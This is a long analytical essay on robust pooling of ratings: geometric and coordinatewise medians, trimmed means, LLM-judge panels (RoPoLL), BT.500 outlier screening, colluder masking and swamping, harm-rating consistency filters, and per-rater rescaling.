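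*On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (2021) gives an example in which the coordinatewise median and the geometric median differ. Three voters hold the positions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The median of each attribute is 0, so the coordinatewise median is (0, 0, 0), even though each voter gave one attribute a 1. The geometric median is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

Acharya and colleagues argue that separate medians miss false scores that look normal on each attribute but are strange in combination. In their example, three competent judges give scores near (2.5, 2.5) on a scale from 0 to 5, and a corrupted judge gives (0, 5). The geometric median stays close to the competent judges' scores, but the example doesn't show separate medians failing. They also stay close, because three of the four scores on each attribute are near 2.5.

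The separate medians and the geometric median differ more clearly when two of three judges are wrong in different ways. Suppose each of the two gives 0 or the maximum at random on five attributes. On average they agree on half of the attributes, and on those the separate medians equal their extreme score. Their two sets of scores are usually far apart, so the geometric median tends to stay closer to the honest judge's scores. Colluders can remove this advantage by submitting identical scores. The geometric median then equals those scores, because the point shared by two of the three judges has the smallest total distance to all three.

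If one of three judges is corrupted and the two honest judges are within a distance *r* of the truth, the geometric median of all three ratings is within 1.15*r* of the truth, wherever the corrupted judge's point lies. The developer first has to put the attributes on comparable scales, because distances depend on the units. Otherwise, an attribute scored from 0 to 100 would count for far more than one scored from 0 to 4.

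### RoPoLL's tests with AI judges

RoPoLL is short for Robust Panel of LLM Judges, and its raters are language models, not people. Developers increasingly ask several models to score an answer and then average their scores. Acharya and colleagues replace the average with the geometric median. Their theorem about the average starts from a formula for its bias:

$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_i\,(\mu_i - y^*)$$

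Here *y*\* is the true score, α*ᵢ* is the chance that judge *i*'s score is corrupted, and μ*ᵢ* is the average of that judge's corrupted scores. As with any mean, one judge can make the bias arbitrarily large. If that judge's corrupted scores lie *NB*/α*ᵢ* above the true score and the other judges are right on average, the bias is exactly *B* for any number of judges *N*.

The proof works only if scores can fall outside the scale. Faulty software may produce such scores, but on a scale from 0 to 4, rejecting them limits the bias to 4 times the average α.

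In the experiments, 13 open-weight models with 4 billion to 675 billion parameters scored answers from three datasets. Trained human annotators supplied the reference scores for one dataset, HelpSteer 2. The main tests used four juries of three models each. The researchers replaced 0 to 50% of the individual scores with four types of false scores, then measured the root-mean-square error (RMSE) against the reference scores.

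| False scores | Mean compared with geometric median | Separate medians compared with geometric median |
|---|---|---|
| Zero on every attribute | Within 0.3 points | About the same |
| Mirror image of the reference score | Within 0.3 points | About the same |
| Zero or the maximum at random on each attribute | Worse: 1.45 against 1.18 in one jury at 30% corruption | Worse |
| Random values centred far above the scale | Far worse: 4,951 against 9.2 in one jury at 40% corruption | About the same |

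The largest ratio, about 540 to 1, is the least useful of these results. The false scores in that test were mostly impossible values that a range check would have caught. An error of 9.2 is also too large to be useful on HelpSteer 2's scale from 0 to 4. The random extremes are a better test because they stay within the scale. The geometric median reduced the error in that test by about 19% compared with averaging the same three judges' scores.

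Acharya and colleagues explain the near-tie on zeros by saying that such corruption roughly preserves the mean, but zeros pull the mean down whenever the true score is above zero. The size of the jury is a simpler explanation. Suppose the true score is 3, and each of three judges independently returns 0 on 30% of items and the correct score on the rest. At least two judges return 0 on 21.6% of items, where both kinds of median are therefore wrong by 3 points. Their RMSE is 1.39. The mean is wrong more often but usually by less, and its RMSE is 1.20. In this simplified case, the medians have the lower RMSE only if each judge fails on fewer than one item in six.

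Without any added corruption, the geometric median's error was at most 6.4% higher than the mean's, and typically 0.9% higher. In another test, which replaced scores with the reference score plus random noise, all three methods improved as more scores were replaced, presumably because the noisy copies were more accurate than the judges' scores. The mean did slightly better than the other two methods.

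Errors fell sharply as juries grew from one judge to three, then levelled off at four, the largest size in that test. Acharya and colleagues attribute this to correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 between the judges' scores, which would make even a large jury worth no more than about two independent judges. But their formula requires the correlation between the judges' errors. Two accurate judges will give similar scores to the same good and bad answers even if their errors are unrelated.

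The researchers added all the corruption artificially. The natural failures they counted were answers their software couldn't read, on average 0.6% of scores on HelpSteer 2 and 3.4% on HelpSteer 3. The results support using a robust average for small AI juries when false scores are rare or wildly wrong. They don't show how well it would work with human contributors, who may coordinate their ratings or sincerely disagree.

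### When honest opinion is lopsided or divided

*Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* notes that much of the classical theory of trimmed means assumes honest ratings are symmetric. Under that assumption, the mean, the median and every trimmed mean estimate the same value. If honest ratings are skewed, they estimate different values, and the difference remains even with unlimited honest data.

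Suppose 100 people rate an answer about a religious custom. Seventy give it 80, and the thirty who follow the custom give it 20. The mean is 62 and the median is 80. A 10% trimmed mean gives 65 and a 20% trimmed mean gives 70. In general, if a minority with a share *m* of the ratings is at one end, its weight in the trimmed mean is

$$\frac{m-\alpha}{1-2\alpha}$$

as long as α is smaller than *m*. At 20% trimming, the thirty people's weight falls from 30% to about 17%. It reaches zero once the trimming share reaches 30%, and under a median any minority in this position has no weight at all. The minority could change its ratings from 20 to 0 without moving the median.

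This can change which answer the developer prefers. Suppose everyone rates a second answer 70. The second answer wins by 70 to 62 under the mean, loses by 80 to 70 under the median, and ties under the 20% trimmed mean. If a developer trains a model on medians and the majority outvotes the same thirty people on one question after another, the model learns to give answers they dislike, even though each median is computed correctly.

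The thirty low ratings might also have come from colluders trying to lower the score of a good answer, in which case 80 would be the right score and 62 the distorted one. Choosing a median means treating a large group at one end as a distortion to limit, while choosing a mean treats it as part of the opinion being measured. Deciding which is right requires information beyond the item's ratings, such as who the raters are or how they rate other items.

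### Incentives to exaggerate

Contributors who know how the developer pools ratings may adjust what they report. Suppose each contributor has a favourite value for the item's final score and is less happy the further the score is from it in either direction. Economists call such preferences *single-peaked*. A pooling rule is *strategyproof* if no contributor can get a final score they prefer by reporting something other than their favourite value.

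With an odd number of contributors, the median is strategyproof. Take seven people whose favourite values are 58, 60, 61, 62, 63, 64 and 65. If all are truthful, the median is 62. If the person who wants 58 reported 0, the median would still be 62, and reporting something above 62 could only raise it. The same reasoning applies in reverse to those who want more than 62, and the person who wants 62 already has it.

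With an even number of contributors, someone can gain slightly by misreporting, because the usual median averages the two middle values. If an eighth person who wants 67 joins, the median of the truthful reports becomes 62.5. The person who wants 62 can report 61 instead, which makes the middle values 61 and 63 and the median exactly 62. The developer can prevent this by always taking the lower of the two middle values.

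When ratings are pooled by taking the mean, almost everybody has a reason to exaggerate. The eight truthful reports average 62.5. The person who wants 58 can bring the mean to exactly 58 by reporting 22. Those who want a higher result then have a reason to raise their reports. This can continue until three people report 0, one reports 96 and four report 100, when no one can gain by changing their report alone. The mean is then 62, close to the truthful result, but the individual ratings no longer show what anyone thinks. A developer who used them to measure spread or compare contributors would get meaningless results.

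Trimming doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate. A 10% trimmed mean of eight ratings might drop one from each end, leaving six that average 62.5. If the person who wants 60 reports 50, the 50 is trimmed and the honest 58, which had been trimmed before, is counted instead. The trimmed mean falls to 62.2, closer to what that person wants. Louis, Nuñez and Xefteris (2023), in *Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation*, found formally and in experiments that voters kept polarising their reports at all but the most extreme levels of trimming. They also reported in their working paper, *Trimming Extreme Opinions in Preference Aggregation* (2019), that trimming brings the outcome closer to what the median voter wants. A developer who trims to discourage exaggeration may therefore get results closer to a median while the reports remain exaggerated.

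The median's guarantee applies to sincere people who want a particular score. Several people who want an answer to score 100 can truthfully say so and still shift the median by up to its maximum bias.

When ratings cover several attributes, taking the median of each attribute separately protects better against strategic misreporting than the geometric median does, according to *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*. This protection applies only to individuals acting alone. For example, if three voters' real positions are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the separate medians give (0, 0, 0), which is at a distance of 1 from each voter. No voter can get a closer result by misreporting alone, but if all three report (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the result is only 0.82 from each voter's real position.

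## Outlier filters and whom they remove

An *outlier filter* removes only the ratings that lie beyond a threshold distance from the rest. A 20% trimmed mean, by contrast, drops two ratings from each end of every set of ten, even if all ten contributors are honest and nearly agree. The filter's threshold usually depends on the spread of the ratings, so the filter may remove nothing from one item and several ratings from the next. Colluders can therefore influence the threshold through their ratings.

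Some filters remove single ratings, and others remove contributors and all their ratings. Dong and Williamson (2020), in *A Pyramid Recurrent Network for Predicting Crowdsourced Speech-Quality Ratings of Real-World Signals*, did both with 180,000 ratings of speech recordings from Mechanical Turk. They rejected a worker's responses for malicious behaviour, such as random scoring, or for leaving more than 20% of a task unanswered. They then looked for single ratings that lay far from the others, and at the last step deleted a rating only if two detection algorithms flagged it.

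Removing all of a contributor's ratings makes sense if their odd ratings on some items suggest they were careless on the rest. If the odd ratings are sincere, removal also discards many ratings that nobody had reason to doubt.

### The BT.500 screening rule

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, maintains a standard called BT.500 for experiments in which people judge picture quality. In the edition of May 2023, the ITU (2023) asks laboratories to process their data with the standard's own statistical techniques, so that they can exchange results. Li and Bampis (2016), in *Recover Subjective Quality Scores from Noisy Measurements*, set out its rule for rejecting contributors, which has four steps:

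1. For each item, compute the mean, the standard deviation and the *kurtosis* of its ratings. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the distances from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. It equals 3 for a normal distribution and is higher when a few ratings lie far out.
2. If the kurtosis is between 2 and 4, treat the ratings as normal and set the threshold at 2 standard deviations from the mean. Otherwise, set it at √20, or about 4.47, standard deviations.
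3. For each contributor, count the ratings at or beyond the upper threshold (*p*) and those at or beyond the lower threshold (*q*).
4. Reject the contributor if *p* + *q* is at least 5% of the items and |*p* − *q*|/(*p* + *q*) is below 0.3.

The last condition for removal is that a contributor's outlying ratings are split fairly evenly between high and low. Someone with seven high outliers and five low ones scores 2/12, or 0.17, and is removed if those twelve make up 5% of the items. Someone with twelve high outliers and no low ones scores 1 and stays. The rule therefore removes erratic contributors but keeps those who are consistently generous or strict. It also keeps colluders whose outlying ratings are all high, however extreme or numerous those ratings are.

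Researchers still use this rule, including for AI-generated images. For *VTONQA* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 40 volunteers rated 8,132 computer-generated pictures of people trying on clothes, and the researchers screened the volunteers with the full rule. For *MIEScore*, Xu, Duan and colleagues (2026) collected 1.62 million ratings of edited images, with 15 people judging each image. Their screening excluded no contributors, but they also removed individual outlying ratings, which made up 5.24% of the total.

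Those two results don't fit the rule as Xu and colleagues describe it, which is to exclude anyone whose ratings are more than 5% outliers. If no remaining contributor exceeded 5%, the total couldn't either. Their description leaves out the symmetry condition, which may have kept some contributors in.

### How colluders hide one another

The ten ratings in the running example have a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 16.0. Each false 100 is 30 points above the mean, or 1.87 standard deviations, so a rule that removes ratings more than 2 standard deviations out keeps both. (*A Simple Model for Subject Behavior in Subjective Experiments* (2020) divides by *n* − 1 when it computes the standard deviation, as the figure of 16.0 does. Li and Bampis divide by *n*, which gives 1.97 and the same outcome.)

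With only one colluder, the nine ratings would have a mean of 66.7 and a standard deviation of 12.8. The single 100 would be 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the rule would remove it. Adding a second 100 increases the spread enough that the rule removes neither.

Masking sets a limit on any rule of this kind. Suppose a share ε of contributors all give the same false rating, at a distance *d* from the honest mean, and the honest ratings have variance *s*². The pooled mean moves εd towards the colluders, so they are (1 − ε)*d* away from it. The pooled variance is (1 − ε)*s*² + ε(1 − ε)*d*². Their squared distance from the mean, in standard deviations, is therefore

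$$z^2 = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2 d^2}{(1-\varepsilon)s^2 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)d^2} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,d^2}{s^2 + \varepsilon d^2} < \frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

Moving the false ratings further out brings *z*² closer to (1 − ε)/ε, but never up to it. A rule with a threshold of *k* standard deviations can flag the colluders only if (1 − ε)/ε is greater than *k*², which means that ε has to be below

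$$\frac{1}{1+k^2}$$

Above that share, identical colluders can report any number without being removed. The same formula limits the rule on a small panel, because a single false rating among *n* has a share of 1/*n*, which may be large enough to escape removal.

| Threshold *k* | Share at which identical colluders always escape | Fewest raters with which a lone false rating can exceed the threshold |
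|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 6 |
| 2.5 | 13.8% | 8 |
| 3 | 10% | 11 |
| √20 | 4.8% | 22 |

Dong and Williamson used a threshold of 2.5 and gave each task to five workers. No rating can exceed that threshold in a set of only five, so the filter could only work on ratings pooled across recordings, not on each recording separately. *MIEScore* had 15 raters per image, which is too few for any rating to exceed the √20 threshold. That threshold applied whenever the kurtosis test classed an image's ratings as non-normal, so no rating of those images could count as an outlier.

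The kurtosis test adds another problem because colluders also change the kurtosis. When their ratings are very far from the rest, the kurtosis approaches 1/(ε(1 − ε)) − 3, which is above 4 for any share below about 17%. BT.500 then switches to the looser threshold, which colluders who give identical ratings escape once their share exceeds 4.8%. It therefore flags such colluders only if their share is below 4.8% or between about 17% and 20%. BT.500 also keeps the lone 100 among nine ratings, which a plain 2-deviation rule removes, because the kurtosis of those nine ratings is 6.5.

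A filter that uses the median and the rescaled MAD avoids most of this. The ten ratings have a median of 63.5 and a rescaled MAD of 4.4, so each 100 is about 8 robust deviations from the median, while the most distant honest rating, 58, is only 1.2 away. With a threshold of 3, the filter removes only the two false ratings, and the mean of the remaining eight is the honest mean, exactly 62.5. Neither the median nor the 20% trimmed mean came as close.

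The colluders can evade the filter by staying inside its threshold. If each reports 76 instead of 100, their ratings are 2.8 robust deviations out, the filter keeps them, and the mean of all ten is 65.2. This error of 2.7 points is more than twice the error the same two people could cause in the 20% trimmed mean. A robust filter followed by a plain average works very well against crude attacks but less well against colluders who know the threshold.

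### Honest contributors who get flagged

*Swamping* is the opposite error, in which a filter flags honest ratings. Colluders can cause it deliberately by reporting 62 and 63, which shrinks the rescaled MAD to 2.2. This moves the honest ratings of 58 and 67 from 1.5 to just over 2 robust deviations from the median. A filter with a threshold of 2 would delete those two ratings and keep both false ones.

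Swamping also happens without colluders. In a large, normally distributed sample, 4.6% of ratings lie more than 2 standard deviations from the mean, and the figure is slightly lower with 15 raters. Xu and colleagues removed 5.24%, which is not much more than the rule would delete if every contributor were careful and sincere.

BT.500 allows 5% of a contributor's ratings to be outliers, which is barely more than chance produces. In an idealised, very large panel of honest, equally precise contributors who each rate 200 items with normally distributed errors, the average contributor has 9.1 outlying ratings, and the limit is 10. About 43% of contributors reach that limit by chance. Because chance outliers fall on both sides, most of these contributors also meet the symmetry condition, and the rule rejects roughly 30% of the panel. The true figure is probably much lower, because small real panels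 produce fewer outliers. Losing some honest contributors at random also does little harm to an average beyond making it less precise.

Losing people who share an opinion does more harm. In the earlier example of the religious custom, where 70 people give 80 and 30 give 20, the standard deviation is 27.5. The thirty are 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, so a 2-deviation rule keeps them. Because they make up 30% of the panel, above the 20% limit, masking protects them just as it would protect colluders. The median, however, is 80 and the MAD is zero, so a robust filter treats any rating other than 80 as infinitely far away. Even if the majority's ratings varied enough to give a rescaled MAD of 5, the thirty would be 12 robust deviations from the median. Replacing the standard deviation with the MAD therefore makes a filter much more likely to remove sincere minorities as well as colluders.

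### Reducing weight instead of deleting

Li and Bampis think it is excessive to discard all of a contributor's scores when perhaps only some are unreliable. They instead keep every contributor and estimate how far to trust each one. They assume that a rating is the sum of the item's quality, the contributor's *bias* (a habit of scoring high or low) and random error. The error comes from the contributor's *inconsistency* and from the *ambiguity* of the content, since some scenes are harder to judge than others.

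With *r* for the rating that contributor *s* gives to item *e*, the item's estimated score is

$$x_e = \frac{\sum_s w_{es}\,(r_{es} - b_s)}{\sum_s w_{es}}, \qquad w_{es} = \frac{1}{v_s^2 + a_c^2}$$

where *b* is the contributor's bias, *v* is their inconsistency and *a* is the ambiguity of the content *c*. The method starts from plain averages with every bias at zero. It updates the biases, inconsistencies, ambiguities and scores in turn, and repeats until the scores settle. As with Bradley–Terry scores, someone has to fix a zero point, because adding a point to every bias and subtracting one from every score would predict the same ratings.

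If the ambiguity is 5 points on a 100-point scale, a contributor with an inconsistency of 5 has a weight of 1/50, and one with an inconsistency of 15 has a weight of 1/250, a fifth as much. *ZREC*, by Zhu, Ak and colleagues, estimates the same three quantities from z-scores (ratings rescaled by a mean and a standard deviation) and also adjusts contributors' weights without fully rejecting anyone.

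Li and Bampis tested their method on two sets of viewers' video ratings. In one set, from Netflix, a software fault had scrambled the scores of four viewers, and the model estimated very high inconsistency for all four. In further tests, the researchers deliberately corrupted ratings and compared the method with a plain mean, a mean after BT.500 rejection, and a mean after z-scoring and rejection.

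When they scrambled every score from some of the viewers, their method was substantially more stable than the other three. BT.500 identified only some of these viewers. When they instead replaced scores at random across all viewers, their method had no advantage, because each viewer then had about the same amount of corruption and the method had no bad viewer to give less weight.

These tests measured how far each method's scores moved from its own result on the unaltered ratings, so they show resistance to disturbance, not which method is most accurate. Scrambled scores also resemble carelessness more than collusion. A colluder who adds 20 points to everything would gain little, because the model would estimate the bias and subtract it. But suppose a colluder rates 99 items honestly, with an inconsistency of 5 points, and adds 40 points to one favoured item. If the model judges all the residuals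 correctly, the colluder's estimated inconsistency rises only to about 6.4. Ignoring ambiguity, the colluder keeps about 60% of an honest contributor's weight, including on the favoured item.

The model estimates inconsistency from how far a person's ratings stray from everyone else's, after removing the bias. A contributor who agrees with the panel on most subjects but sincerely disagrees about religion will therefore look inconsistent and lose influence on every subject. Soft weighting makes this loss gradual, but it doesn't distinguish dissent from carelessness any better than rejection does.

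### A filter that changed harm labels

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined what filtering does to human ratings of the kind used to train language models in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They argue that many ratings don't express a preference. Decades of survey research show that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. The researchers looked for signs of this in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100.

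In PRISM, researchers examined 683 pairs of similar prompts and found 136 that the same person had scored at least 15 points apart. Many of these are weak evidence of instability, since only 65 had identical prompts and responses. Requiring the same model as well left 44 cases, with scores an average of 35 points apart. One participant scored a chatbot's polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no real preference and 14 reflected an opinion formed on the spot. Because they had selected these cases for being inconsistent, the proportions don't show how common either problem is among all ratings.

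PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, so it compared ratings of prompts with similar meanings. Across three pairs it judged equivalent, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of the 281 comparisons. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of it.

To study filtering, however, they used a different measure, which doesn't depend on repeated or equivalent prompts. Three language models sorted the PluriHarms prompts into harm themes such as self-harm or privacy, and the researchers kept only labels on which all three agreed. For each person *a* and each theme *t* with at least five rated prompts, they computed

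$$\text{inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{variance of the person's ratings within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of equally many of their ratings chosen at random}}$$

A ratio near 1 means that knowing the theme doesn't help predict how the person will rate a prompt. Most people's average ratio was below 1. There was no separate cluster of bad contributors, so the researchers split the panel at the median.

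The more consistent half of raters gave higher harm ratings, by 13.19 points on average. Across individuals, the correlation between inconsistency and mean harm rating was −0.65. The detailed results give the 13 points as the gap between the two halves, although the abstract describes it as a shift caused by filtering. If both halves supplied the same number of ratings, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by about half the gap, or 6.6 points.

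Ghafouri and colleagues then simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five people for each prompt and labelling the prompt harmful or not according to whether a majority rated it above or below 50. They report that filtering out the less consistent people flipped this label for 18.6% of prompts. In an appendix, they report that the label flipped for 17 prompts, compared with the full panel, when they drew only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when only from the less consistent half.

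The percentage is hard to match to these counts. Seventeen prompts are 18.6% of about 91, while 17 and 11 together are 18.6% of about 150. If the percentage combines both halves, filtering out inconsistent people flipped only about 11% of labels. Using a random half of the panel would also flip some labels, because many prompts may have ratings close to 50. The researchers compared each half only with the whole panel, so it is uncertain how many flips were due to inconsistency.

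### Noise or a different view

Ghafouri and colleagues think the gap is a bias caused by unreliable ratings. In their view, pooling everyone equally gives unstable, permissive judgements as much weight as stable ones, and a model trained on the pooled ratings learns too lenient a standard for harm. They say that people who passed attention checks still gave inconsistent ratings, so laziness can't explain all of the inconsistencies. Demographic, political and psychological traits predicted almost none of the variation in inconsistency, which is evidence that the filter doesn't mainly remove one social group.

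The same results could also mean that the filter removes people with more permissive views. Weak demographic predictors don't rule this out, because people from the same background can disagree about what is harmful. The inconsistency ratio gives a stronger reason for doubt, because prompts within a theme can differ in how harmful they are.

Suppose two people each rate five prompts about violence, two serious and three mild, and five harmless prompts on other subjects. The strict person gives 100 to every prompt about violence and 0 to the rest. These ratings have zero variance within the theme, so the ratio is 0, the best possible. The permissive person gives 100 to the two serious prompts and 0 to the other eight. This rule is equally clear, and the person might give exactly the same ratings a year later. But the ratings vary more within the theme than across five random prompts, so the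 ratio is 1.7, worse than chance. The strict person's mean rating is 50, and the permissive person's is 20.

In this invented case, a filter on the ratio removes the more discriminating judge and raises the mean. The measure could therefore produce at least part of the −0.65 correlation even if every judge were perfectly stable. The repeated greetings and reworded reactor prompts are good evidence that some ratings are unstable, but they don't show that the half of the panel with the higher ratios was the unstable half.

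Removing whole contributors also seems poorly suited to the data. In Ghafouri and colleagues' statistical model, differences between themes accounted for more than four times as much variance in the ratio as differences between people. Someone may rate erratically on financial advice but steadily on self-harm, and excluding that person loses both sets of ratings. The researchers acknowledge that they don't yet know whether any such filter makes a better reward model.

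Repeating items would help distinguish unstable contributors from dissenters. If a contributor rates an answer 20 when the panel's median is 80, and rates it 22 a week later, the low score is probably a real opinion. If the second rating is 75, neither score deserves much trust. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats per person. They estimate that 5% repetition would add $250 to a $5,000 collection. A developer could then split the panel by how consistently people rate repeated items instead of by how much their ratings vary within a theme. If the permissive contributors were as stable as the strict ones, the 13-point gap would be a difference of opinion.

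Other kinds of data can help test other explanations. Showing people two wordings of the same request measures their sensitivity to phrasing. An "unsure" option lets people without an opinion say so instead of inventing a number. Interviews can reveal that contributors understand a word such as "helpful" differently, as can statistical tests of whether groups respond differently to particular items. Repeating a question can't detect that problem, because someone with an unusual interpretation may apply it consistently.

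Repetition also misses some contributors a developer would want to exclude. Someone who clicks the same point on the slider every time is perfectly consistent, and the flagged spammers who stood out in Fleisig and colleagues' data behaved much like this. A colluder who gives a favoured model 100 whenever it appears can be just as consistent.

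## Each contributor's own scale

A contributor can look like an outlier just because they use the rating scale differently. If two people think equally well of an answer but one of them rarely rates anything above 70, averaging or filtering their ratings treats the gap as a difference of opinion. Developers therefore often rescale each person's ratings before pooling them. This requires estimating how each person uses the scale, and contributors can distort those estimates too.

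### The affine model

The usual model assumes that each contributor stretches and shifts a common underlying score:

$$y_{ji} = a_j x_i + b_j + e_{ji}$$

Here *xᵢ* is the underlying score of item *i*, and *yⱼᵢ* is the rating that contributor *j* reports for it. The slope *aⱼ* is how many points the rating rises when the underlying score rises by one. The offset *bⱼ* raises or lowers all of the contributor's ratings, and *eⱼᵢ* is random error. Mathematicians call this stretching and shifting *affine*.

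Two people agree that one item is worth 80 and another is worth 40. The first person, with a slope of 1 and an offset of 0, rates them 80 and 40. The second, with a slope of 0.5 and an offset of 30, rates them 70 and 50. The first person's rating is therefore higher for the better item and lower for the worse one. Li and Bampis's model would not correct this difference, because its bias term is an offset and it has no individual slope.

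People use the same slider very differently. WMT, a yearly conference on machine translation, ranks translation systems by human ratings from 0 to 100. In 2022, it had all the annotators for a language pair rate the same set of about 100 sentences. *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation* (Knowles and Lo, 2024) reports that one English–Japanese annotator never gave a rating below 52, although most of the others gave some below 25. Another annotator's 100 ratings were all between 83 and 87.

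Adjusting an annotator's ratings with a slope and an offset can correct a narrow range, but not a differently shaped distribution. Some annotators in the study gave mostly extreme ratings, and others clustered theirs around the slider's tick marks. For scales with a few labelled answers, *Rating the Raters* (2026) uses a Rasch model, which estimates each rater's severity and the thresholds between neighbouring answers. The developer then doesn't have to assume that "agree" and "strongly agree" are a fixed number of points apart.

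A more cautious developer might keep only each person's ranking of the items. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) shows that this discards some information, because the size of the gap between two people's ratings can help identify the better item. Suppose two reviewers each rate one of two items, assigned at random. The lenient reviewer would give the better item 90 and the worse one 80, and the harsh reviewer would give them 40 and 20. If the lenient reviewer gets the better item, it is rated 90 and the worse one 20, so the better item is ahead by 70. Under the opposite assignment, the better item is rated 40 and the worse one 80, so the worse item is ahead by only 40.

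As long as both reviewers rate better items higher, a gap between ratings that favors the worse item is always smaller than the gap that would favor the better item if the reviewers swapped items. A rule that picks the higher-rated item with a probability that grows with the gap therefore beats a coin toss, whereas two one-item rankings contain no information. With ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and the probability set by one of the functions Wang and Shah suggest, the rule is right about 53% of the time in this example.

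### Z-scores and min–max normalisation

The most common correction is the *z-score*, which subtracts the mean of a contributor's own ratings and divides by their standard deviation:

$$z_{ji} = \frac{y_{ji} - \text{mean}_j}{\text{SD}_j}$$

*Min–max normalisation* instead sets each contributor's lowest rating to 0 and highest to 1:

$$m_{ji} = \frac{y_{ji} - \min_j}{\max_j - \min_j}$$

*TangoFlux* (2024), which describes a text-to-audio model, converts its human ratings to z-scores to make annotators comparable. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) does the same with experts' error scores. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) explains that harsh raters record more penalty points in this kind of scoring, so they would dominate the averages without a correction.

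If the affine model holds exactly and there is no random error, both formulas remove the slope and the offset. The z-score is then the difference between the item's underlying score and the average underlying score of the items the contributor saw, divided by the spread of those scores. Z-scores from different people are therefore comparable only if everyone saw items with the same average quality and the same spread. Min–max scores are comparable only if everyone's best items were equally good and everyone's worst items were equally bad.

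Suppose two contributors report underlying scores exactly. Anna sees items worth 80, 70 and 60, and Ben sees items worth 40, 30 and 20. Anna's ratings have a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10, so her z-scores are +1, 0 and −1. Ben's have a mean of 30 and the same standard deviation, so his z-scores are also +1, 0 and −1. Ben's best item, worth 40, now ties with Anna's best and ranks above her other two. Min–max normalisation also gives both contributors the same scores: 1, 0.5 and 0. Either method removes a real 40-point difference in average quality between the two sets of items.

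The developer could not have detected the problem from the six ratings, because Anna might equally have been a generous person rating the same kind of items as Ben. In PRISM, no two people rated the same response, so a low personal average can come from a strict rater or a run of poor answers.

Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, tested whether this affects real rankings. If z-scores corrected only for differences between annotators, removing one translation system would not change the order of the others. She removed the human translations that annotators had rated alongside the machine ones, then recomputed the z-scores. In the older format, where nearly every batch of sentences included every system, the order of the remaining systems changed in 4 of 21 rankings. In a newer format, which kept whole documents together, so each batch included only some systems,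 the order changed in 18 of 25. Most of the changes were small, such as two close systems trading places.

Z-scores also let a dishonest contributor amplify one rating. Suppose someone rates 99 items at 50 and a favoured item at 51. The mean is 50.01 and the standard deviation is about 0.1, so the favoured item's z-score is about 9.9. An honest contributor's z-scores rarely exceed 3. Averaged with nine honest z-scores of 0, that single rating would raise the item's score by about one standard deviation. Min–max normalisation caps the favoured item at 1, but it sets the scale using only a contributor's lowest and highest ratings, so one accidental extreme rating can squeeze all the others together.

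### Why no individual rescaling can work

*Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) proves that a wide class of formulas can't succeed where z-scores fail, even if every contributor is honest and they all agree.

The pooling method should satisfy a property called *sparse unanimity*. Suppose all contributors share the same underlying scores, apart from their own slopes and offsets. Suppose also that any two contributors have at least one pair of items that they both rated, and that neither contributor gave the two items the same rating. If enough people rate every item, the pooled scores should match the shared scores, up to a single slope and offset.

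The theorem covers any rescaling that meets four conditions:

- It uses only the contributor's own ratings.
- It gives the same result whatever slope and offset the contributor used.
- It treats all items alike.
- A small change in a middle rating changes the result only slightly.

The pooling step must compute each item's score from that item's rescaled ratings alone, and it must treat all contributors the same and all items the same. The score must also vary smoothly with the rescaled ratings, stay within a fixed multiple of the largest one, and approach the right answer when many of them do. Z-scores and min–max normalisation meet the conditions on rescaling, and the mean and the median meet those on pooling. No combination of rescaling and pooling that meets these conditions achieves sparse unanimity.

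The proof constructs a case where rescaling destroys the information in the ratings. There are 1,000 items, and each item's true score is its number, from 1 to 1,000. Every contributor rates items 1 and 2 and one other item. Min–max normalisation turns ratings of 1, 2 and 3 into 0, 0.5 and 1, and ratings of 1, 2 and 1,000 into 0, 0.001 and 1. Every item from 3 to 1,000 ends up with a score of 1, and the correlation between pooled and true scores is about 0.08. Z-scores are hardly better, since they give item 3 a score of 1 and item 1,000 a score of 1.15. The correlation tends to zero as the number of items grows, and recruiting more contributors for each item doesn't help.

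Unlike Anna and Ben's ratings, these ratings contain enough information to put everyone on a common scale. Everyone rated items 1 and 2, so a developer could rescale each person's ratings to make the gap between those two items the same for everyone. But each person's scale would then depend on other people's ratings, so corrupted contributors could distort the scales of honest ones.

Knowles suggests having every annotator rate a common calibration set, but this uses up ratings that could go to other sentences. In WMT's 2022 ratings, half of the English–Japanese annotators rated no more than 800 sentences beyond the common 100. A calibration set also doesn't remove the problem of trust. Someone who marks the common items 20 points below their real opinion will look strict, and the correction will add 20 points to everything else they rate.

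### Shrinkage towards the population

PEBS, Raj's method, uses a reward model as the common yardstick. It replaces *xᵢ* in the affine model with the reward model's prediction for the answer, then fits a slope and an offset for each contributor. (Raj trained the reward model on preferences from the same dataset, so the yardstick isn't independent of the people it measures.)

A separate fit is unreliable for someone with few ratings. Wang and Shah give small samples as one reason that such corrections fail in practice, and they quote a chair of the 2012 ICML machine-learning conference who found normalising reviewers "significantly harmful". *Shrinkage* is the standard remedy. It moves each person's estimate part of the way towards the population average:

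$$\hat\theta_j = \omega_j\,\hat\theta_j^{\text{own}} + (1-\omega_j)\,\hat\theta_{\text{pop}}, \qquad \omega_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V_j}$$

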